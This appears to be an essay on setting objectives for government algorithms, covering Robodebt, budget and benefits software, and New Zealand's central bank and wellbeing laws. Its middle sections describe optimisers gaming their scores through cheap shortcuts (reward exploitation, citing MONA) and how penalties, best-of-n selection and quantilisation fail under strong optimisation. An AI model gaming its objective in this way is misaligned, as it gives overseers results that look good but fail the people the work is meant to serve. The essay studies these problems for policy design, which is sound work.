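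The number of chronic conditions is still an imperfect target. Doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. Like the Austrian model, a model of illness predicts who is badly off, not who will gain most from help. Someone with six well-managed conditions may need the programme less than someone with two who keeps forgetting their insulin. A hospital could find a better target by offering places at random to some eligible patients and measuring who benefits, including how they rate their own lives.

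### What governments are building in 2026

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Georgetown University, 2026), Sidhu and Merluzzi find that many of these uses involve looking for fraud, non-compliance and other risks. The agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 models to help check four to five million claims a day. The tax authority uses AI to choose which returns to audit.

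The inventory counts systems, not money or people affected, so it cannot show exactly how much effort agencies put into catching fraud. Roughly half of recent uses were for internal work such as finance, personnel and buildings. Sidhu and Merluzzi accept that fraud is real and worth stopping, but they are concerned that comparatively few systems seem designed to help eligible people claim benefits. Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too difficult.

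A savings objective would make this worse, because it counts an unclaimed benefit as a saving. Suppose an agency can spend $1 million either on software that prevents $5 million in fraud or on software that helps eligible people claim $20 million. An algorithm that minimises public spending would choose the first, and would reject the second even if it were free. An algorithm that counts money wrongly paid and money wrongly withheld equally would choose the second. How much weight to give each kind of error is a political choice, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero.

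Sidhu and Merluzzi offer Wisconsin as a better model. The state used AI to process licences for nurses, builders and other workers faster, and issued 35% more in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. It estimated that people earned an extra $54 million by starting work sooner. More people may also have applied, so AI probably did not cause the whole increase. Still, the state was measuring something applicants cared about. An agency that also tracked wrong approvals would have a fairly complete objective.

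The choice of data also affects who gets help. Peru uses a national system that classifies households by poverty to decide who can receive support. In research reported in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi argue that such systems change how a government defines poverty and who deserves help. A family whose hardship does not appear in the data can be left out even if officials intend to help the poorest.

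At the end of May 2026, New Zealand's parliament passed the Social Security Modernisation Bill under urgency, a procedure that shortens debate. According to PSA (2026), the country's largest trade union, which opposed the bill, the law opens the way to automated decisions on benefits. The union has an interest in protecting public sector jobs, but it could also cite a report from the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank. That report used Robodebt as a warning and recommended that AI support rather than replace human judgement in decisions that affect people's rights.

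Automation need not repeat Robodebt. New Zealand could start by having software raise payments as soon as records show that someone is entitled to more, while keeping a person in charge of decisions to cut, stop or reclaim a benefit. A mistaken increase would cost the government some money, and it could correct the payment later, but wrongly stopping a payment because two databases disagreed could leave someone unable to pay the rent before an official looked at the case.

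## Testing, limiting and changing the objective

Australian officials could have checked Robodebt's averaging against a hundred old payslips before sending any letters. Designers can test an objective function just as easily, and the first test requires only the model they already have.

### Changing several assumptions at once

Suppose the invented government's algorithm minimises weight × debt ratio + unemployment. The algorithm raises spending if the weight on debt is below a threshold, and cuts spending if the weight is above it. The threshold depends on the multiplier and on when the algorithm counts the debt.

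| Multiplier | Threshold, debt counted after one year | Threshold, debt counted once output is back on its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | None: it always spends | 0.70 |

With a weight of 0.2, the algorithm raises spending in all six cases, so a minister can act without settling the argument about multipliers. With a weight of 1, it raises spending in two cases and cuts it in four. In that case, the minister should see both budgets and the assumptions behind each.

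Designers often change one assumption at a time, so they can miss cases where changing two together reverses the algorithm's decision. Suppose the weight is 0.35, the multiplier is 0.6 and the algorithm counts debt after one year. In this case, it raises spending. It still raises spending if the designers either lower the multiplier to 0.4 or count debt later, but it cuts spending if they do both.

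### Looking for the cheapest way to score well

The next test is to look for the cheapest way to raise the score. If the invented country's GDP is €600 billion, lowering unemployment by 0.1 points through general spending costs about €2 billion. Enrolling 10,000 unemployed people on full-time courses at €5,000 each costs €50 million and lowers the rate by the same amount while the courses last. An algorithm that controlled both budgets would fill the courses first, whether or not they taught anything useful. Designers can find many such shortcuts by running the optimiser in a simulation without its usual limits and reading the actions that score best.

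They could then count people on courses as unemployed until they find work, and look for the next shortcut. *MONA* (2025), a paper on stopping AI systems from exploiting their rewards, says such patching is usually reasonable at present but relies on assumptions that don't always hold. Marklund and colleagues add that designers can typically rule out any failure they identify, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

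### Past cases

Past cases can test the objective as well as the forecasts. Suppose debt was 92% of GDP and unemployment 5% in one year, and debt was 88% and unemployment 9% in another. If ministers of all parties agree that the first year was better, a percentage point of debt should have less weight than a percentage point of unemployment. Otherwise, the algorithm would not rank the first year higher. A few dozen comparisons like this can rule out many weights that seemed reasonable.

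Designers should test the forecasts on the figures available at the time, because later revisions would give the algorithm information that no minister had. The records cover only what happened under the policy the government chose, so designers have to estimate the effects of the algorithm's choice. They also can't use the records to find out how the objective would work in conditions that have never occurred.

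### Checks while the algorithm is in use

Once the algorithm is running, officials need some measures that it does not optimise. If unemployment falls by half a point because 50,000 people found jobs, employment should rise by about 50,000, or 0.3% of the country's 16 million adults. If it rises by less than 25,000 within a year, people have probably left the unemployment count without finding work. Disability claims, successful appeals and the backlog of repairs can serve as similar checks. Managers' bonuses should not depend on these measures, because that would turn the measures into targets too.

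The government should decide in advance what would trigger a review, since officials who have promoted an algorithm may be slow to see a bad result as a reason to stop. Only a change larger than the usual noise in the data should trigger one. The government also needs fixed review dates, because some harm, such as neglected maintenance, builds up too slowly to set off any trigger. For a benefits system, a stronger rule is to let the objective expire unless somebody renews it.

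### Limits and penalties

A hard limit works best when it allows for forecast errors. Under the debt limit of 90.5%, the invented government could raise spending by 2.3% of GDP, which brought forecast debt exactly to the limit. If forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, debt will exceed the limit about half the time. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the government wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limit, it has to aim for 90.0%. That leaves no room for extra spending and results in nearly 70,000 fewer jobs.

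A penalty for departing from current policy is more flexible. If the algorithm minimises unemployment plus 0.05x², where x is the change in spending, it raises spending by 3% of GDP instead of 4%. Doubling the penalty halves the increase to 1.5%. Treating the current budget as a safe starting point is sensible in an ordinary year but could delay the response to a sudden slump.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example that can show how strong such limits need to be. An AI system can give three answers, and its scoring model overrates a rare, bad one.

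| Answer | How often the system normally gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The system's normal answers have an average quality of 0.74. If it always gives the highest-scoring answer, C, quality falls to 0.4. A standard penalty for departing from normal behaviour produces

new probability ∝ normal probability × e^(λ × score)

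where λ is the strength of optimisation. At λ = 30, the system gives answer A 92% of the time. At λ = 300, it gives answer C 94% of the time. Designers could instead generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or choose at random among the answers that score best.

| Method | Quality with gentle optimisation | Quality with strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from normal behaviour | 0.86 (λ = 30) | 0.43 (λ = 300) |
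| Best of several answers | 0.84 (4 answers) | 0.47 (100 answers) |
| Random choice among the top-scoring answers | 0.88 (top half) | 0.40 (top 2%) |

Each of the three methods helps in moderation but fails if designers apply it too strongly. In practice, nobody knows the true quality of each option, so the right strength is hard to judge. *MONA* notes that this is especially hard if the people overseeing a system can't tell when it is exploiting its reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting a system also limits how much good it can do.

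*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a bound on how far choosing the best of n answers can move a system from its normal behaviour. On a standard statistical measure, the bound is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for four answers and 3.6 for a hundred. It keeps growing with n, so it protects people only if somebody caps the number of answers.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a version with added randomness. As the number of answers grows, ordinary selection favours answers with larger and larger scoring errors. With the added randomness, the average error settles at s²/σ, where s is the typical size of the scoring errors and σ is the amount of randomness. But the randomness also limits improvement. If σ equals s, the chance that the chosen answer scores at least as well as a normal one never exceeds 76%, however many answers the system generates.

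*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead gives unfamiliar answers lower scores, and proves that this beats ordinary selection in a simplified setting. These results are about language models, so a finance ministry could borrow the methods but would have to work out for itself how strongly to apply them.

### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, coined the term "quantilisation" for choosing at random among the best options. The designers start from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the budgets that officials might propose. The algorithm ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

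No action is then more than ten times as likely as in ordinary practice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, reports that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the government followed ordinary practice. Choosing from the top 1% raises that limit to a hundred times. If one in a million ordinary budgets would be a disaster, an algorithm that chooses from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous one. This guarantee does not apply to a maximiser. With the scoring bug described earlier, picking at random from the best 300 budgets worked far better than picking from the top ten.

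The guarantee depends on ordinary practice being safe. The Australian benefits department routinely averaged income, so a quantiliser based on its past decisions would have kept producing false debts. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. A government that chose from the top 10% of options every year for a decade could become ten billion times as likely as under ordinary practice to follow one particular ten-year path, such as cutting maintenance every year.

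People may also object to chance in public decisions. A claimant who missed out on a training place in a random draw could reasonably want a better explanation. For a national budget, the algorithm could draw five budgets at random from the top tenth and let ministers choose one.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that software should treat a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those and poor evidence about others. The method has four steps:

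1. List many objectives that the designer might really have.
2. For each, work out how good the behaviour produced by the stated objective would have been in the situations the designer considered.
3. Give more probability to the objectives for which that behaviour would have been good.
4. In a new situation, choose the action that does best under the worst of the plausible objectives.

The researchers tested this with a simulated robot crossing a grid. The designer had considered only maps with dirt and grass, but the new maps also contained lava. A robot that followed the stated objective literally could walk into the lava. The other robot avoided it, because an objective that heavily penalised lava fitted the designer's original maps as well as one that didn't. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when other software first classified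 each square as dirt, grass or target, because having to reason from behaviour on classified terrain made it harder to work out which objectives were plausible and how uncertain to be about them.

Suppose the designers of an employment objective had considered only deep slumps, when extra spending didn't raise prices. In those slumps, an objective that ignores inflation leads to the same budget as one that counts a point of inflation as much as a point of unemployment. The two lead to different budgets in the invented economy, where spending does raise prices. Taken literally, the employment objective leads to a 4% increase in spending. An algorithm that guards against the worse result under the two objectives chooses 1.5%.

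This caution can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one before. Its choices also depend on what it compares outcomes with. If it uses the starting position, it tends to stay there when it is very uncertain, which would be a poor response to a banking crisis. The method also needs a list of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one.

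The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. A finance ministry could do this easily. Its algorithm could report that the best budget depends on how bad 3.6% inflation would be and request a judgment, though somebody would need the authority to give one.

### Who sets a central bank's goal

Central banks have dealt with this question for decades. Economists distinguish goal independence, a bank's freedom to choose its goals, from instrument independence, its freedom to choose how to meet them. Debortoli and colleagues consider goal independence hard to justify in a democracy, and instrument independence less contentious if the bank is accountable for its results. In practice, some central banks also decide part of their goal.

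| Central bank | Who set the general goal | Who put a number on inflation |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Congress, in 1977 | The bank, in 2012 |
| European Central Bank | EU governments, by treaty | The bank, in 1998 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Parliament | The finance minister, in a document called the remit |

No advanced country has told its central bank to maximise a complete formula for social welfare. Debortoli and colleagues think this is sensible because a short mandate is easier to explain, makes the bank easier to hold to account, and may be more robust when economists disagree about the right model. The same reasons favour a short objective for a budget algorithm, even if a longer one would describe people's welfare better.

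Without a vote in Congress, the Federal Reserve has also changed what it means by maximum employment. From 2020 its statement of goals referred to "shortfalls" of employment from the maximum, which meant that low unemployment alone was not a reason to raise interest rates. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve removed that word. It now says that employment may sometimes exceed current estimates of the maximum sustainable level without necessarily threatening price stability.

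An algorithm following the 2020 wording would penalise unemployment only when it is above the estimated full-employment rate. The squared penalty in the Fed economists' formula applies both above and below that rate. The 2025 wording matches neither approach exactly because it lets policymakers judge whether low unemployment is a danger, and a programmer would need to ask them how they make that judgement.

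### New Zealand's employment objective

New Zealand added an employment objective and removed it within five years. For nearly 30 years, the Reserve Bank's only goal for monetary policy had been stable prices. A Labour-led government added "maximum sustainable employment" in a law passed in 2018 that took effect in 2019.

In 2023 a new coalition of the National, ACT and New Zealand First parties promised to remove the Reserve Bank's employment goal. Nicola Willis, the finance minister, argued in Scoop's *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation* that two goals with no order of priority raised the risk of a policy mistake. RNZ (2023) reported that opposition parties called the repeal pointless and a backwards step. New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* (2023) became law on 19 December and returned the bank to a single goal. The minister's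 new remit took effect the next day, according to the New Zealand Gazette (2023).

The New Zealand Treasury doubted that the change would matter much. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) cites the Reserve Bank's finding that the employment goal had made no material difference to the Bank's decisions. Employment had been at or below its sustainable level when inflation was weak and above it when inflation was strong, so the same interest rates served both goals. The goals would conflict if inflation and unemployment were both high, but that is rare.

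The Treasury supported putting price stability first, partly because employment is harder to measure and because people's expectations affect inflation. It recommended doing this through the remit alone, because its officials feared that changing the law would make later changes easier and that frequent changes would weaken confidence in the bank's independence.

Under the current remit, the bank aims for inflation of 1% to 3%, with a focus on 2%. It still considers employment when it tries to avoid unnecessary swings in the economy, according to EconoTimes' *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026).

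The employment goal became an issue again in the 2026 election, with unemployment at 5.7%. Labour promised to restore the goal, reduce debt and return to surplus (interest.co.nz, *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate*). Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, also favoured restoring it, although his party belonged to the coalition that had removed it (interest.co.nz, *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'*). Economists told BusinessDesk that restoring it would make little difference (*Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial*).

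The final count on 27 November gave the three coalition parties 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. They would need support from Opportunity, a party with seven seats (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). The left-wing parties could not form a government even with Opportunity's support. The election itself did not change the bank's only formal objective, price stability.

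### Wellbeing in New Zealand's budget law

New Zealand also put wellbeing into its budget law in 2020. The finance minister had to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide each budget and later explain how they had guided it. The Treasury had to report on the country's wellbeing every four years. The law set no weight for wellbeing against debt, and the government could choose any objectives it thought would support long-term wellbeing.

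Ministers could therefore comply by relabelling their existing goals. The New Zealand Government's *Budget Policy Statement 2026* lists the government's goals as a more productive economy, better public services and government books "back in order", and then states that these are also its wellbeing objectives. The 2024 statement took the same approach.

The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended removing the requirements. It cited an assessment by Derek Gill, a public policy researcher, that wellbeing budgeting had made no appreciable difference to major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. Officials also considered making the rules stricter, for example by defining wellbeing and requiring outcomes that people could check later. They rated this option above the existing law but below repeal, because it would restrict future governments and might not last.

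The Treasury's own quality reviewers found that its consultation was too narrow because officials had spoken only to other public bodies. The *Public Finance Act Submission* by WEAll Aotearoa, which campaigns for a wellbeing economy, called the repeal a significant step backward. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, supported the repeal.

New Zealand's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* took effect on 1 July. It repealed the duty to explain how wellbeing objectives had guided the budget, and removed "and wellbeing" from the heading of that part of the law. Scoop reports that the bill also ended the duties to state wellbeing objectives and to produce the four-yearly report. Governments must still state long-term objectives for spending, revenue, the balance between them, debt and net worth. They may also set wellbeing goals.

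Neither the employment goal nor the wellbeing goals seem to have changed many decisions. The employment goal rarely conflicted with the inflation goal, and the wellbeing goals were too vague to conflict with other goals. If the government had been required to write its wellbeing objectives as a formula, the missing weights and measures would have been obvious. A sensitivity test would then have shown whether removing the objectives changed the budget.

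### Time inconsistency

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a government should delegate the objective it actually holds. Economists have a well-known reason to doubt this, called time inconsistency. A plan can look best when a government announces it but no longer look best once people have acted on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977.

Suppose the economy can sustain unemployment of 5%, but the government would like 3%. Its loss is

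loss = (inflation − 2)² + 4 × (unemployment − 3)²

and each point of inflation above what people expected lowers unemployment by half a point. The government promises 2% inflation, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. If it keeps its promise, unemployment is 5% and the loss is 16. If it lets inflation rise to 4%, unemployment falls to 4% and the loss is only 8. Breaking the promise therefore looks attractive.

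Workers then expect 4% inflation, and the government's best choice becomes 5%. This continues until inflation reaches 6%, when raising it further is no longer worthwhile. Unemployment is back at 5%, and the loss has doubled from 16 to 32. The government made sensible choices every year but ended up worse off than if it had been unable to choose.

### Rogoff's conservative central banker

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that society could gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. This banker would have less reason to break a promise to keep inflation low, so people would expect lower inflation. But the banker would also do less to limit unemployment after an economic shock.

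The model now includes a shock that would raise unemployment by two points in half of all years and lower it by two points in the rest if the bank did not respond. The bank can respond after wages have been agreed. The last column shows each banker's score under society's loss function, which gives unemployment a weight of 4.

| Banker's weight on unemployment | Average inflation | Rise in unemployment after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
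|---|---|---|---|
| 4, the same as society's | 6% | 1.0 points | 40 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.6 points | 27.9 |
| 0 | 2% | 2.0 points | 32 |

The best objective to delegate is different from society's own. Society does better with a banker who gives unemployment a quarter of the weight society gives it than with one who gives it the same weight. A banker who ignores unemployment altogether is worse than the quarter-weight banker, because the shocks do too much harm.

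This depends on the policymaker wanting unemployment below its sustainable level and being unable to make a promise that people believe. The government must also find a banker with the right preferences and resist dismissing them when unemployment rises.

A policymaker who aims for the sustainable rate of 5% has no reason to break the promise. The banker with society's weights then produces an average loss of 8, compared with 10.9 for the conservative banker. Debortoli and colleagues also assume that the central bank can commit itself, and cite evidence that the Federal Reserve largely does. This helps explain why they recommend a high weight on economic activity, while Rogoff argues for a lower one.

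Independence is also open to a democratic objection, because an independent central banker who overestimates sustainable unemployment could keep people out of work for years, and voters couldn't remove the banker. Some laws let the government intervene. New Zealand's government, for example, can suspend a monetary policy objective for up to 12 months. In 2023 the Treasury advised against using this power because investors might conclude that governments would override the bank whenever they liked.

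In principle, an algorithm could do better than either banker. The average loss would be 24 if it kept average inflation at 2% but responded to shocks as society would want. But people would have to believe that ministers would not change the algorithm once wages had been agreed, and this conflicts with the need to correct a bad objective quickly. A reasonable compromise is to make ordinary changes only at scheduled reviews, with notice, and to keep an emergency stop that ministers could use only under published conditions.

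Rogoff's reasoning might also justify giving a budget algorithm a higher weight on debt than voters would choose, because governments often promise to save in good years and then don't. The designers would have to say that the weight was a deliberate correction. Otherwise, a later minister might take it as a measure of how much society cares about debt and add a second correction.

### Experts, parliaments, citizens and machines

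Experts can keep an objective consistent, face less pressure from the next election, and can tell ministers when an objective will not do what the ministers intend. But knowing how many jobs a budget creates doesn't qualify anyone to decide what a job is worth. The modest debt goals in the Slovenian study show how easily economists can make political choices while setting up a calculation.

Parliaments have the authority to make such choices but often write laws that avoid them. Austria gave its employment service two duties without ranking them, and New Zealand's wellbeing law had no weights. Members of parliament could instead vote on outcomes, which are easier to judge than weights, and the designers could work out which weights fit their votes.

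A random selection of citizens could also study the question first. Ireland asked 99 citizens to study abortion before its 2018 referendum, and voters approved the change that most of the group had recommended. A group of this size can still differ from the public by chance. If 55% of people would choose higher spending after hearing the evidence, a random group of 99 has about a one in six chance of containing a majority against it. Deliberation also doesn't automatically protect minorities, and neither did the votes in Democratic AI. Citizens' assemblies therefore seem better suited to advising a parliament than to replacing it.

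The fourth position is to keep the algorithm advisory, as the Federal Reserve does with its computed interest-rate paths. This works when the people receiving the advice have time to question it and can see alternatives. It works less well in a busy benefits office, where an adviser may accept nearly every score. Agencies should record how often staff overrule the software and whether they were right to. If staff almost never overrule it, the software is making the decisions, even if it is officially advisory.

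For a budget, parliament should probably set the targets, the limits and a range of acceptable weights, and experts should build the model. The algorithm would then generate options, and ministers would choose one and be accountable for the result.

AI company leaders disagreed publicly about a much larger version of this question in November 2026. Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, an AI company, thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

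Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Budget software could do either. It is governing if it decides how much unemployment to accept for lower debt, but it is completing a task if parliament has made that decision and the software only finds the cheapest way to carry it out.
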